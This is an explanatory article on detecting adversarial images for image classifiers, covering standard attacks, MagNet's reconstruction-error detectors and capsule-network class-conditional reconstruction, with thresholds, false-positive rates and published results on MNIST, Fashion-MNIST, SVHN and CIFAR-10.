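# Detecting adversarial images by reconstruction error and cycle consistency, and the limit set by false positives

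## Adversarial images, detectors and their two kinds of error

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make an image classifier give it the wrong label. The change can be too faint for a person to see. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) shows three altered versions of an ostrich photograph that a widely used classifier labels "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum", though each still plainly looks like an ostrich.

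A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that look adversarial. One family of detectors rebuilds the image from what the network has computed about it, then checks how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, or whether the classifier still gives it the same label. Any detector can miss an attack or flag a clean image, meaning one that nobody has tampered with. A stricter test usually misses fewer attacks but flags more clean images, so judging a detector requires both error rates.

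### How a small change can flip a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A neural network, whose weights are learned from labelled examples, turns this list into one score per class. A final step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). f(x) denotes the label that the classifier gives to image x.

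Now take a clean image x with correct label y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so f(x) = y. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, define an adversarial image as x′ = x + δ with f(x′) ≠ y, where δ, the perturbation, is small by some agreed measure of distance. (An image that the classifier gets wrong without any help is an ordinary mistake and falls outside the definition.)

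At first it was unclear why so small a δ should be enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by ε · m · n. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) the score rises by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs of average weight had changed from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them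 for the same method to work, because designers favour near-linear components that are easy to train.

### How large a change still counts as small

Without a size limit on δ, an attacker could simply paste in a different picture. Researchers measure the size in three main ways, where δᵢ is the change to one input number:

- L∞ distance: max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single number.
- L2 distance: √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean distance.
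- L1 distance: Σ |δᵢ|, the total change added up over the whole image.

A common bound is an L∞ distance of 8/255. Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets every value in the image move up to eight steps up or down. A value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image move the full eight steps, then on a scale from 0 to 1 the L∞ distance is 0.031, the L2 distance about 1.74 and the L1 distance about 96. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 on that scale gives a distance of exactly 1 on all three measures. The first perturbation is therefore much smaller by L∞ but much larger by L1, so whether an image counts as "slightly changed" depends on the distance used. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the usual distances matches human judgement of similarity perfectly.

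The usual bound also varies with the pictures. Four public collections supply most of the test images:

- MNIST, from 1998, holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built as a harder drop-in replacement, has the same format and the same number of images, but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags from the online shop Zalando.
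- SVHN, which Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, collected from Google Street View, contains over 600,000 colour images of house-number digits.
- CIFAR-10, as its maker Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, cat, frog and truck.

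In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) let attackers change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN. The usual limit on MNIST is 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after quite heavy tampering. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) caution against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because results on it do not carry over reliably to CIFAR-10.

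### The standard attacks

Four attacks recur, and all of them use the gradient. For every input number, the gradient gives the rate at which some quantity computed by the network changes as that number changes. Often that quantity is the loss, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss:

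x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the strongest attack of this type, repeats the step many times at a smaller size and, after each one, pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest L2 change that does the job, by minimising

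‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the wrong class's score overtakes the others, and c sets how much that counts against staying close to the original. The elastic-net attack (EAD) of Chen and colleagues adds a third term, β · ‖x′ − x‖₁, which favours changes confined to few pixels. With β = 0 it turns back into CW.

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation to a fixed ε and may fail within that limit, so their success rates mean little unless ε is reported too. Even FGSM, which takes only one step, does a lot of damage to an unprotected network. Mądry and colleagues had an MNIST network that labelled 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. These attacks are old for the field but still in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, runs FGSM and PGD for L∞, CW for L2 and EAD for L1, with a default L∞ bound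 of 8/255.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label t, so that f(x′) = t. The difficulty also depends on t, since some classes lie closer to the original than others. Qin and colleagues (2019) draw t at random from the wrong classes.

A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights. In the capsule-network experiments of Qin and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows the target network's architecture, trains a substitute with the same architecture, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the target. This can work because an image that fools one network often fools another.

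A defence-aware attacker knows about the detector and builds an image to fool both it and the classifier. Having the classifier's weights doesn't make an attacker defence-aware, since a white-box PGD attack may use all of them without accounting for the detector. Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by their knowledge of the detector: a zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of it, a limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how it was trained, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also has its parameters. In their view, any detector worth considering should easily catch a zero-knowledge attacker.

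### Why researchers turned to flagging

The obvious defence against adversarial images is a classifier that still labels them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had yet managed this, and they gave the difficulty as the reason others had turned to detection.

The main method for labelling attacked images correctly is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues used it that same year to produce a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, a real gain that they themselves called "far from satisfactory". Progress since then has been steady but incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 98 such networks from the public catalogue RobustBench, with entries from 2018 to 2024, all tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On average, they label 53.44%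 of attacked images correctly. The most robust one reaches 75.28%, but it scores 93.6% on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary network's 99.5%, and this loss of accuracy occurs even when there is no attack.

Detecting an adversarial image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector does not have to recover the right label. Its owner can often leave the classifier unchanged, in which case the defense causes false alarms on clean images instead of wrong labels. Qin and colleagues (2020) add a third possible outcome, deflection, in which the attack succeeds only by changing the image into, for example, a 0 that people also read as an 8.

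### Networks that rebuild their input

The autoencoder is the simplest network that reconstructs images. Its encoder turns an image into a list of features, usually much shorter than the image, and its decoder turns that list back into an image. Training adjusts both to minimize the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. The remaining distance, usually measured as L2, is the reconstruction error. Netzer and colleagues trained autoencoders on house numbers and kept only the encoders, as a source of features for reading digits, but a detector based on reconstruction needs the decoder too.

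Capsule networks combine a classifier with a decoder. An ordinary classifier ends in one score per class, whereas the network that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, designed for MNIST ends in one vector per class: ten vectors, one for each digit, of 16 numbers each. The length of a vector stands for the probability that its digit is present. Its direction describes how the digit looks, for instance how thick or slanted the strokes are. To make lengths usable as probabilities, the network rescales each raw vector s to

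v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖)

This doesn't change the vector's direction and keeps its length below 1. A raw length of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, while a raw length of 3 becomes 0.9. The longest vector determines the label, and the group of units that produces it is called the winning capsule.

The decoder sits on top of this layer. During training it receives the vector for the correct class, with all the others set to zero, and learns to rebuild the image from those 16 numbers. Sabour and colleagues added it to improve classification, and the error rate on MNIST test images fell from 0.35% to 0.25%. They also used it to see what the numbers encode, by changing one at a time slightly and looking at how the rebuilt digit changed. The correct class of a new image is unknown, so in the detectors of Qin and colleagues the decoder uses the winning capsule's vector.

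### Counting misses and false alarms

Three rates describe how a classifier and its detector do together:

false positive rate = clean images flagged ÷ clean images tested

success rate = attacks that fool the classifier ÷ attacks attempted

undetected rate = attacks that fool the classifier and escape the detector ÷ attacks attempted

For N targeted attacks, with tᵢ the label that attack i aims at, the last two are

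S = (1/N) · Σ [f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ]

R = (1/N) · Σ [f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ and the detector passes x′ᵢ]

where a bracket counts as 1 if its content is true and 0 otherwise. For untargeted attacks, f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ replaces the first condition.

Suppose a detector receives 100 clean images and 100 attacks. It flags 5 of the clean images, a false positive rate of 5%. Eighty of the attacks fool the classifier, a success rate of 80%. The detector flags 65 of those 80 and misses 15, so the undetected rate is 15% of all attacks.

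Whether the detector flags the other 20 attacks doesn't affect that figure, which is why Qin and colleagues introduced the undetected rate. Earlier work had reported the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, a measure that can penalise a detector for passing an attack that had already failed. But the undetected rate divides by all attempts and can never exceed the success rate, so a low value may come from either a classifier that is hard to fool or a detector that works well. In the example, the detector missed 15 of the 80 successful attacks, or nearly 19%.

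## Flagging images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly

The simplest way to use an autoencoder's reconstruction is to measure its distance from the original image and flag the input if the distance is too large. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) built a defence around this check. Attackers have since defeated MagNet, so it is mostly of historical interest, although newer detectors still set their thresholds the same way.

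MagNet trains only on clean images. Some earlier detectors were trained on examples of attacks, and Meng and Chen noted that one of them flagged many clean images when trained on faint perturbations and missed faint perturbations when trained on strong ones.

### Why an attacked image should be hard to rebuild

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Handwritten digits differ from one another in far fewer ways (slant, stroke thickness, the size of a loop), so they should lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold.

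*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes an example of this, a set of 698 images of one sculpted face. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but only the camera position and the lighting vary. Two numbers describe the camera position and one describes the lighting, so the images should lie on a three-dimensional surface.

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of ordinary images, but the estimates are low. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a range of 7 to 13 for MNIST, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports values far below the number of pixels for CIFAR-10, SVHN and several larger collections. But estimates vary widely by method. The eight methods in the 2025 survey gave values from 7.9 to 84.7 for images of the digit 1 alone.

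An autoencoder trained on clean images learns to rebuild points near the surface where those images lie. If the surface has ten dimensions and each image has 784 pixel values, then on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the surface. The rest is perpendicular to it, and the autoencoder was not trained to rebuild that part. If it leaves that part out, the rebuilt image differs from the input by roughly what the attacker added.

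But attackers don't choose perturbations at random, and the argument doesn't rule out a perturbation that runs along the surface. Meng and Chen treated the idea as an assumption that their results supported. They acknowledged that they might have gotten those results only because the attacks at the time were too weak.

### From reconstruction error to a threshold

With ae(x) for the autoencoder's rebuilt version of x, the reconstruction error is

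E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where p = 1 gives the L1 distance and p = 2 the L2 distance. A higher p gives more weight to the largest single difference. The detector then works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean images.
2. Run a separate set of clean images, the validation set, through it and record E(x) for each.
3. Choose a false positive budget, the largest share of clean images that the detector may flag. Set the threshold t to the lowest value that keeps the validation set within this budget.
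4. Flag any new input with E(x) > t and pass the rest.

Meng and Chen write "highest" in the third step, which must be a slip, since a high enough threshold flags nothing and so meets any limit on false positives. The detector uses a global threshold, meaning that the same t applies to every image, whatever its class.

Suppose the validation set has 20 images and the budget is 5%, which allows one false alarm. The five largest errors are 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3. We set the threshold t to 2.4, which flags only the image with an error of 3.3, because any lower threshold would flag at least two images, or 10%. The detector then flags an image with an error of 2.9 and passes one with an error of 2.2, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Since we chose t without using any adversarial images, the budget limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch.

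Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate takes many validation images. MagNet had 5,000 for each dataset and allowed each MNIST detector a false positive rate of 0.1%, or five images. A threshold based on the five images with the highest reconstruction error is not very precise. Because of sampling error, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.23%.

A higher allowed false positive rate is easier to hit. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which describes a detector based on errors inside the classifier's layers, reports a threshold set on 5,000 clean images for a 5% false positive rate. The detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 clean images. When the clean images were of a markedly different kind, it could flag too many, and resetting the threshold on the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play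 Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same rule to set its threshold, with a 2% rate as its example. Its score counts suspicious features inside a model that handles both images and text.

### What MagNet caught

On MNIST, Meng and Chen's MagNet used two reconstruction-error detectors, one with the L1 distance and one with L2. On CIFAR-10, it used a single L1 detector with a false-positive limit of 0.5%, plus two detectors, limited to 1% each, that compared the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction. MagNet then ran any image that passed every detector through an autoencoder, called the reformer, to try to remove any remaining perturbation before classification.

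They therefore count an attack as stopped in their headline figures if a detector flags it or the classifier labels the reformed image correctly. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence. The CW attack fooled both unprotected classifiers every time, but MagNet stopped 99.5% of L2 CW attacks on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Its worst results were 92.0% on MNIST, against a version of CW that limits how many pixels change, and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, against an iterative attack with an L2 size of 0.25. Some of the other tests were very easy. The FGSM attacks on MNIST used an ε of at most 0.01, a thirtieth of the usual limit, and the unprotected classifier already labelled over 91% of those images correctly.

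MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop raised the error rate from 9.4% to 13.2%, though Meng and Chen call it small.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced a rival method, reports results for MagNet's detectors without the reformer. They caught 91.77% of attacks on MNIST with a false positive rate of 0.40%. On CIFAR-10, they caught only 50.36% with a false positive rate of 1.28%, even with the help of the two detectors that consult the classifier. The rival method, which compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it, caught 69.08% on MNIST and 60.87% on CIFAR-10 at the same false positive rates.

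### Why small perturbations get through

Write r = x − ae(x) for what the autoencoder gets wrong on a clean image, and Δ = ae(x + δ) − ae(x) for the change that the perturbation δ causes in the reconstruction. The error on the attacked image is then

E(x + δ) = ‖r + (δ − Δ)‖

Only δ − Δ, the part of the perturbation that the autoencoder fails to copy, can raise the error. If the autoencoder copies none of the perturbation (Δ = 0) and δ is orthogonal to r, the L2 error is √(‖r‖² + ‖δ‖²). The orthogonality assumption is reasonable because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.

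If a clean image has an error of 2.0, a perturbation of size 0.3 raises the error to 2.02, and one of size 0.5 raises it to 2.06. Reaching the threshold of 2.4 from the example above would take a perturbation of size about 1.33. The errors of clean images differ by far more than 0.02 or 0.06 because some images are harder to rebuild than others, so the increase from a small perturbation is hard to distinguish from that variation.

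Granese, Picot and colleagues measured this effect in *MEAD* (2022). They attacked classifiers for both datasets with an L2 version of PGD, kept the attacks that fooled the classifier, and found the threshold at which MagNet's detection stage caught 95% of them. The table shows the share of clean images that the detection stage flagged at that threshold.

| L2 size of the perturbation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
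|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| 0.25 | 66.8% | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.8% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 64.4% |

A detector that flagged images at random would have to flag 95% of clean images to catch 95% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, MagNet did no better than random flagging at the two smallest attack sizes and barely better at 0.5. On MNIST, reconstruction error was useless at 0.125 and almost perfect at 1, probably because an autoencoder rebuilds a blank background so easily that stray marks stand out.

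Meng and Chen knew that detection would be weak here and relied on the reformer to deal with faint perturbations. The CW attack has a confidence setting that makes the wrong class win by a wider margin but requires a larger change to the image. At intermediate settings on CIFAR-10, the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors were not yet effective, so the combined result dipped. It still stayed above 80% at every setting, at least against an attacker who didn't know about MagNet.

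### When the autoencoder copies the perturbation too

At the other extreme, the autoencoder reproduces the whole perturbation. Then Δ = δ, so the two cancel and the attacked image has the same error as the clean one. A network that copies its input does this for every image, and training it to rebuild clean images well does not discourage copying.

The design of MagNet's autoencoders did little to prevent it either. The hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 version hold three numbers for each of the 1,024 pixel positions, which makes 3,072, as many as the image itself. One of the two MNIST autoencoders holds 2,352 numbers for a 784-pixel image. Nothing in their shape forces these networks to discard anything. (Meng and Chen did add noise when training the CIFAR-10 version, which pushes it towards removing faint noise.)

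In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on high-quality photographs and tested whether its reconstruction error could identify damaged ones. The typical pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, works out at about 0.00070 for clean images and 0.00073 for images with the strongest blur. Averaged over 16 kinds and levels of damage, the error ranked a damaged image above a clean one 50.4% of the time, about what chance would give. A variational autoencoder, which keeps its features close to a fixed random distribution, did even worse on blur. It reconstructed blurred images more accurately than clean ones because blurred images contain less fine detail.

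These were ordinary kinds of damage, not attacks, and the plain autoencoder detected added noise perfectly. Adversarial perturbations often look more like noise than blur, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. It does show that a low error may depend more on how easy an image is to copy than on whether it is clean.

A bottleneck, a hidden layer too small to hold a copy of the image, keeps an autoencoder from copying every input, but the autoencoder can still accurately reconstruct inputs unlike its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows why. A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of d numbers projects every input onto a flat d-dimensional surface, and it reconstructs any point on that surface perfectly, however far the point is from the training data. For example, if all the clean data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and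 (1, 1), the point (1000, 1000) also has an error of zero.

A nonlinear network trained on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a bottleneck of only two numbers, behaved the same way. One artificial image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The failure didn't appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, which makes it harder to decide whether to trust a particular detector.

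A tight bottleneck also makes clean images harder to rebuild. Their errors grow, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives within the limit, and small perturbations become harder to detect. Yamaç and colleagues tried to avoid this by training the network to restore slightly damaged images while keeping its output away from the damaged version. The average score rose from 0.504 to 0.929, but the network rebuilt clean images less accurately.

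### How later attacks defeated MagNet

Meng and Chen argued that a white-box attacker who also knows MagNet's parameters can treat the classifier and MagNet together as a single classifier and attack it with the usual methods. They never claimed that MagNet would withstand such an attacker. In their CIFAR-10 test, which left out the detectors, accuracy fell to practically zero when the attacker knew which autoencoder was in use.

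They proposed instead that the defender train several autoencoders, pick one at random and keep the choice secret. An attacker might then know everything about the design except the weights in use. With eight autoencoders, accuracy against an attack built for one of them was about 81%, roughly what we would expect if the defence always fails when it picks the one the attack was built for and works over 90% of the time otherwise.

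Carlini and Wagner refuted this weaker claim the same year in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Their attacker had no access to the defender's autoencoders and still succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 change needed was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an unprotected classifier, an increase too small to matter much.

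A year later, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks could get past MagNet without the attacker knowing it was there. At the best settings, about 90% of EAD attacks got past the default MNIST version and about 80% got past the CIFAR-10 version, compared with 10% and 52% of CW attacks. They trained their own copies of MagNet and could not reproduce the protection that Meng and Chen had reported, so weaker copies may partly explain these success rates. But the MNIST copy still stopped 90% of CW attacks while letting most EAD attacks through.

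Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the MNIST version. Autoencoders with 256 filters per layer instead of three rebuilt images better but let through slightly more EAD attacks, up to 94.3%. With the detectors that compare classifier outputs added, the default version let through 55.6% of the attacks, but accuracy on clean images fell from 99.13% to 97.75%.

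## Reconstructing the image from the predicted class

A plain autoencoder does not use the classifier's label. If an attacker gets a classifier to label a 4 as "3", the autoencoder still receives an image that looks like a 4 and rebuilds a 4, so the wrong label does not affect the reconstruction error.

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed rebuilding the image from the features of the predicted class alone. The decoder must then rebuild the 4 from the features for 3. If it draws a 3, the result differs from the input by far more than the attacker's change. In their example, FGSM alters a 6 and a 9 so that a capsule network labels both "1". The network rebuilds the clean digits as a recognisable 6 and 9, but its reconstructions of the altered digits look more like 1s. The three researchers later joined Qin and colleagues (2019) in testing the same detector against stronger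 attacks, including PGD and CW.

### How much the class can add

The triangle inequality gives a rough idea of the gain. Write Dₜ for the set of all images that the decoder can produce from the features of class t. If an attacked image x + δ gets the label t, its reconstruction lies somewhere in Dₜ, so its error is at least

min ‖z − x‖₂ − ‖δ‖₂, with the minimum over all z in Dₜ

The first term is the distance from the clean image to the nearest image the decoder can produce for class t. If the nearest 3 is 7.0 away from a particular 4, a perturbation of L2 size 1.5 leaves an error of at least 5.5, whatever its direction. A plain autoencoder with a clean error of 2.0 would have an error of about 2.5 for the same perturbation, even if it reproduced none of the perturbation.

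The bound also holds for perturbations along the surface where natural images lie. The argument for plain autoencoders could not rule out such perturbations. Frosst and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require attacked images to lie off that surface, because it conditions the reconstruction on the predicted class.

The weak point is Dₜ. The bound is only useful if the decoder cannot draw a 4 from the features for 3, and nothing in the training guarantees that. The decoder receives features for 3 only when the training image is a 3, so its output for unusual values of those features is anyone's guess. Qin and colleagues (2020) give an example in which PGD makes a network label a 4 as "3". The network's reconstruction from the capsule for 3 still looked enough like a 4 for the network to label it "4". (Their cycle-consistency detector looks for exactly this disagreement.)

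Some clean images are also close to two classes. Sabour and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that their network misclassified as a 3. The decoder reconstructed it as a 5 from one capsule and as a 3 from the other, and both were plausible readings of the image. For such an image, the first term of the bound is small and conditioning on the predicted class adds little.

### From the winning capsule to a flag

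For an input x, the detector works as follows:

1. The capsule network outputs a label f(x) and one vector per class.
2. A mask sets every vector to zero except v, the vector of the winning capsule.
3. The decoder, which has two hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 units, turns the masked vectors into an image r(v) of the same size as the input.
4. The detector computes the L2 distance d(x) = ‖r(v) − x‖₂.
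5. It flags the input if d(x) > θ, where θ is the 95th percentile of the same distance on clean validation images.

This is the class-conditional form of the global threshold detector. It sets θ by the same rule as MagNet but allows a much higher false positive rate. Qin and colleagues (2019) did not tune θ and note that the best value depends on how likely an attack is.

The winning capsule is also a tight bottleneck, unlike the hidden layers of MagNet's autoencoders, so it has little room to copy a perturbation pixel by pixel. Sabour and colleagues observed that their reconstructions keep many details of a digit while smoothing out noise.

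### Three networks with the same number of parameters

To find out whether the gain comes from capsules or from the use of the class, Qin and colleagues (2019) compared a capsule network with two versions of a convolutional neural network (CNN), the ordinary kind of image classifier:

- CapsNet is the capsule network, with the mask described above.
- CNN+CR divides the last hidden layer of a CNN into one group of units per class. The sum of a group is the score for its class, and the decoder receives only the group for the predicted class.
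- CNN+R has no mask, so the decoder receives the whole last hidden layer.

All three have the same number of parameters and had the same amount of training. Their error rates on clean images are close, ranging from 0.6% to 0.7% on MNIST, 9.3% to 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.3% to 10.7% on SVHN.

CNN+CR and CNN+R differ only in the mask, so comparing them shows the effect of rebuilding from one class. Some of that effect may come from a tighter bottleneck rather than from the label, because the mask also leaves the decoder with fewer numbers to work from. Comparing CapsNet with CNN+CR shows what capsules add, but the whole classifier changes too, including how easily an attacker can fool it.

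### Results against standard attacks

The attacks in this test were white-box but did not take the detector into account. The table shows the success rate, then the undetected rate, of untargeted attacks as percentages.

| Dataset and attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST, CW | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
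| Fashion-MNIST, CW | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN, PGD | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| SVHN, CW | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

PGD attacks on MNIST are too easy to detect to show a difference between the networks. With ε = 0.3, the perturbation can reach an L2 size of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and even CNN+R catches every successful attack. CW makes smaller changes, and against it the mask cuts the undetected rate from 63% to 28%, while capsules lower it further, to 19%.

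The gap is even wider for targeted CW attacks on MNIST, with undetected rates of 47% for CNN+R, 8% for CNN+CR and 2% for CapsNet. This fits the bound above, because a randomly chosen target class is often quite unlike the original, whereas an untargeted attack can end at the nearest wrong class, and a reconstruction from that class probably matches the image fairly well.

On Fashion-MNIST, CapsNet has the highest undetected rate of the three models against untargeted PGD (51%), although it is the hardest to fool. Its detector misses about 59% of the attacks that succeed, compared with 24% for CNN+CR. Against targeted PGD, CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate (10%, compared with 19% for CNN+R and 28% for CNN+CR), but only 55% of those attacks fool its classifier. Its detector misses about 18% of the successful attacks and CNN+R's misses 19%, so nearly all of CapsNet's lead over CNN+R in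 that test comes from its classifier being harder to fool.

On SVHN the detector hardly works against CW. The three networks miss between 90% and 95% of successful attacks, while flagging 5% of images at random would miss 95%. The PGD attacks could also make large changes to the image, up to 0.1 (about 25/255), compared with the limit of 16/255 that Qin and colleagues adopted for SVHN a year later. CapsNet still missed 68% of the untargeted PGD attacks.

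Including FGSM and the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), and counting targeted and untargeted versions separately, gives 24 comparisons across the three datasets. CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate, or ties for it, in 21 of them. The mask helps less consistently. CNN+CR does better than CNN+R in 13 comparisons, worse in four and the same in seven. The four worse results all came on targeted, iterated attacks on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Reconstructing from the predicted class usually helps, but the large gains are against CW on the two greyscale datasets.

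Qin and colleagues (2019) also tested black-box PGD attacks on MNIST. Between 1.5% and 7.8% of targeted attacks and between 8.5% and 32.6% of untargeted ones fooled the networks, and the detectors caught all of them. An attacker who also targets the detector does much better, even on MNIST.

### Asking whether another class fits better

Qin and colleagues (2020) added a check that copes better with images that are hard to rebuild, because it compares several reconstructions of the same image. Their local best detector runs the decoder once for each class j, using only the vector vⱼ of that class, and flags the input if

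argminⱼ ‖r(vⱼ) − x‖₂ ≠ f(x)

The test flags an image if a class other than the predicted one reconstructs it best. On a clean image, the winning capsule normally gives the smallest error, probably because training only improves the reconstruction from the correct class. On an attacked image, the capsule for the true class may still describe the content well, and its reconstruction can be closer to the input than the winning capsule's.

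Suppose the global threshold is 7.0. An attacked image of a 4, misclassified as a 3, has a reconstruction error of 6.1 from the capsule for 3 and 4.8 from the capsule for 4. The global threshold detector passes it because 6.1 is below the threshold, but the local best detector flags it because the capsule for 4 gives a lower error. A clean but untidy 4 has an error of 7.4 from the capsule for 4 and at least 9 from every other capsule. The global threshold detector raises a false alarm on this image, but the local best detector doesn't.

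The local best detector needs no threshold because it only checks which error is smallest, not how large it is. The defender therefore has nothing to adjust and can't set the false positive rate to 5%, for example, in advance, because the rate depends on the trained network. If the defender combines the two detectors and flags an image when either detector does, raising θ cannot reduce the combined false positive rate below that of the local best detector alone.

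The local best detector should miss some attacks that the global threshold should catch. Frosst and colleagues printed the reconstructions from all ten capsules for images attacked with FGSM, and none looked sensible, not even those from the predicted or true class. When all ten reconstructions are poor, the predicted class can still have the lowest error, but that error will be large. On SVHN, Qin and colleagues (2020) found that the global threshold was not enough by itself and that combining their detectors always worked best.

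The same comparison between classes can also be used to classify the image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, learned a separate model of the images in each class and used those models to choose the label. Qin and colleagues describe this as in some ways the opposite of their own method, which classifies first and reconstructs afterwards. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) combines parts of both approaches. Its detector checks whether a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images of a given class, can closely reproduce the input when given the class that the classifier chose. If the detector flags the image, it can also use its class models to propose a different label.

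### Fog, blur and random noise

Bad weather and poor cameras also alter images, without any attacker. To test for this, Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, corrupted MNIST digits in 31 ways and selected 15 of them for a standard benchmark. They made the corruptions severe enough that networks made more mistakes, but checked by eye that people could still read the digits. Qin and colleagues (2019) used 17 kinds of corruption, only seven of which are among the final 15. The table shows five rows of their results. The first number is the percentage of images that the network misclassified, and the second is the percentage that it both misclassified and failed to flag.

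| Corruption | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Dotted line | 4.3 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Changed contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |

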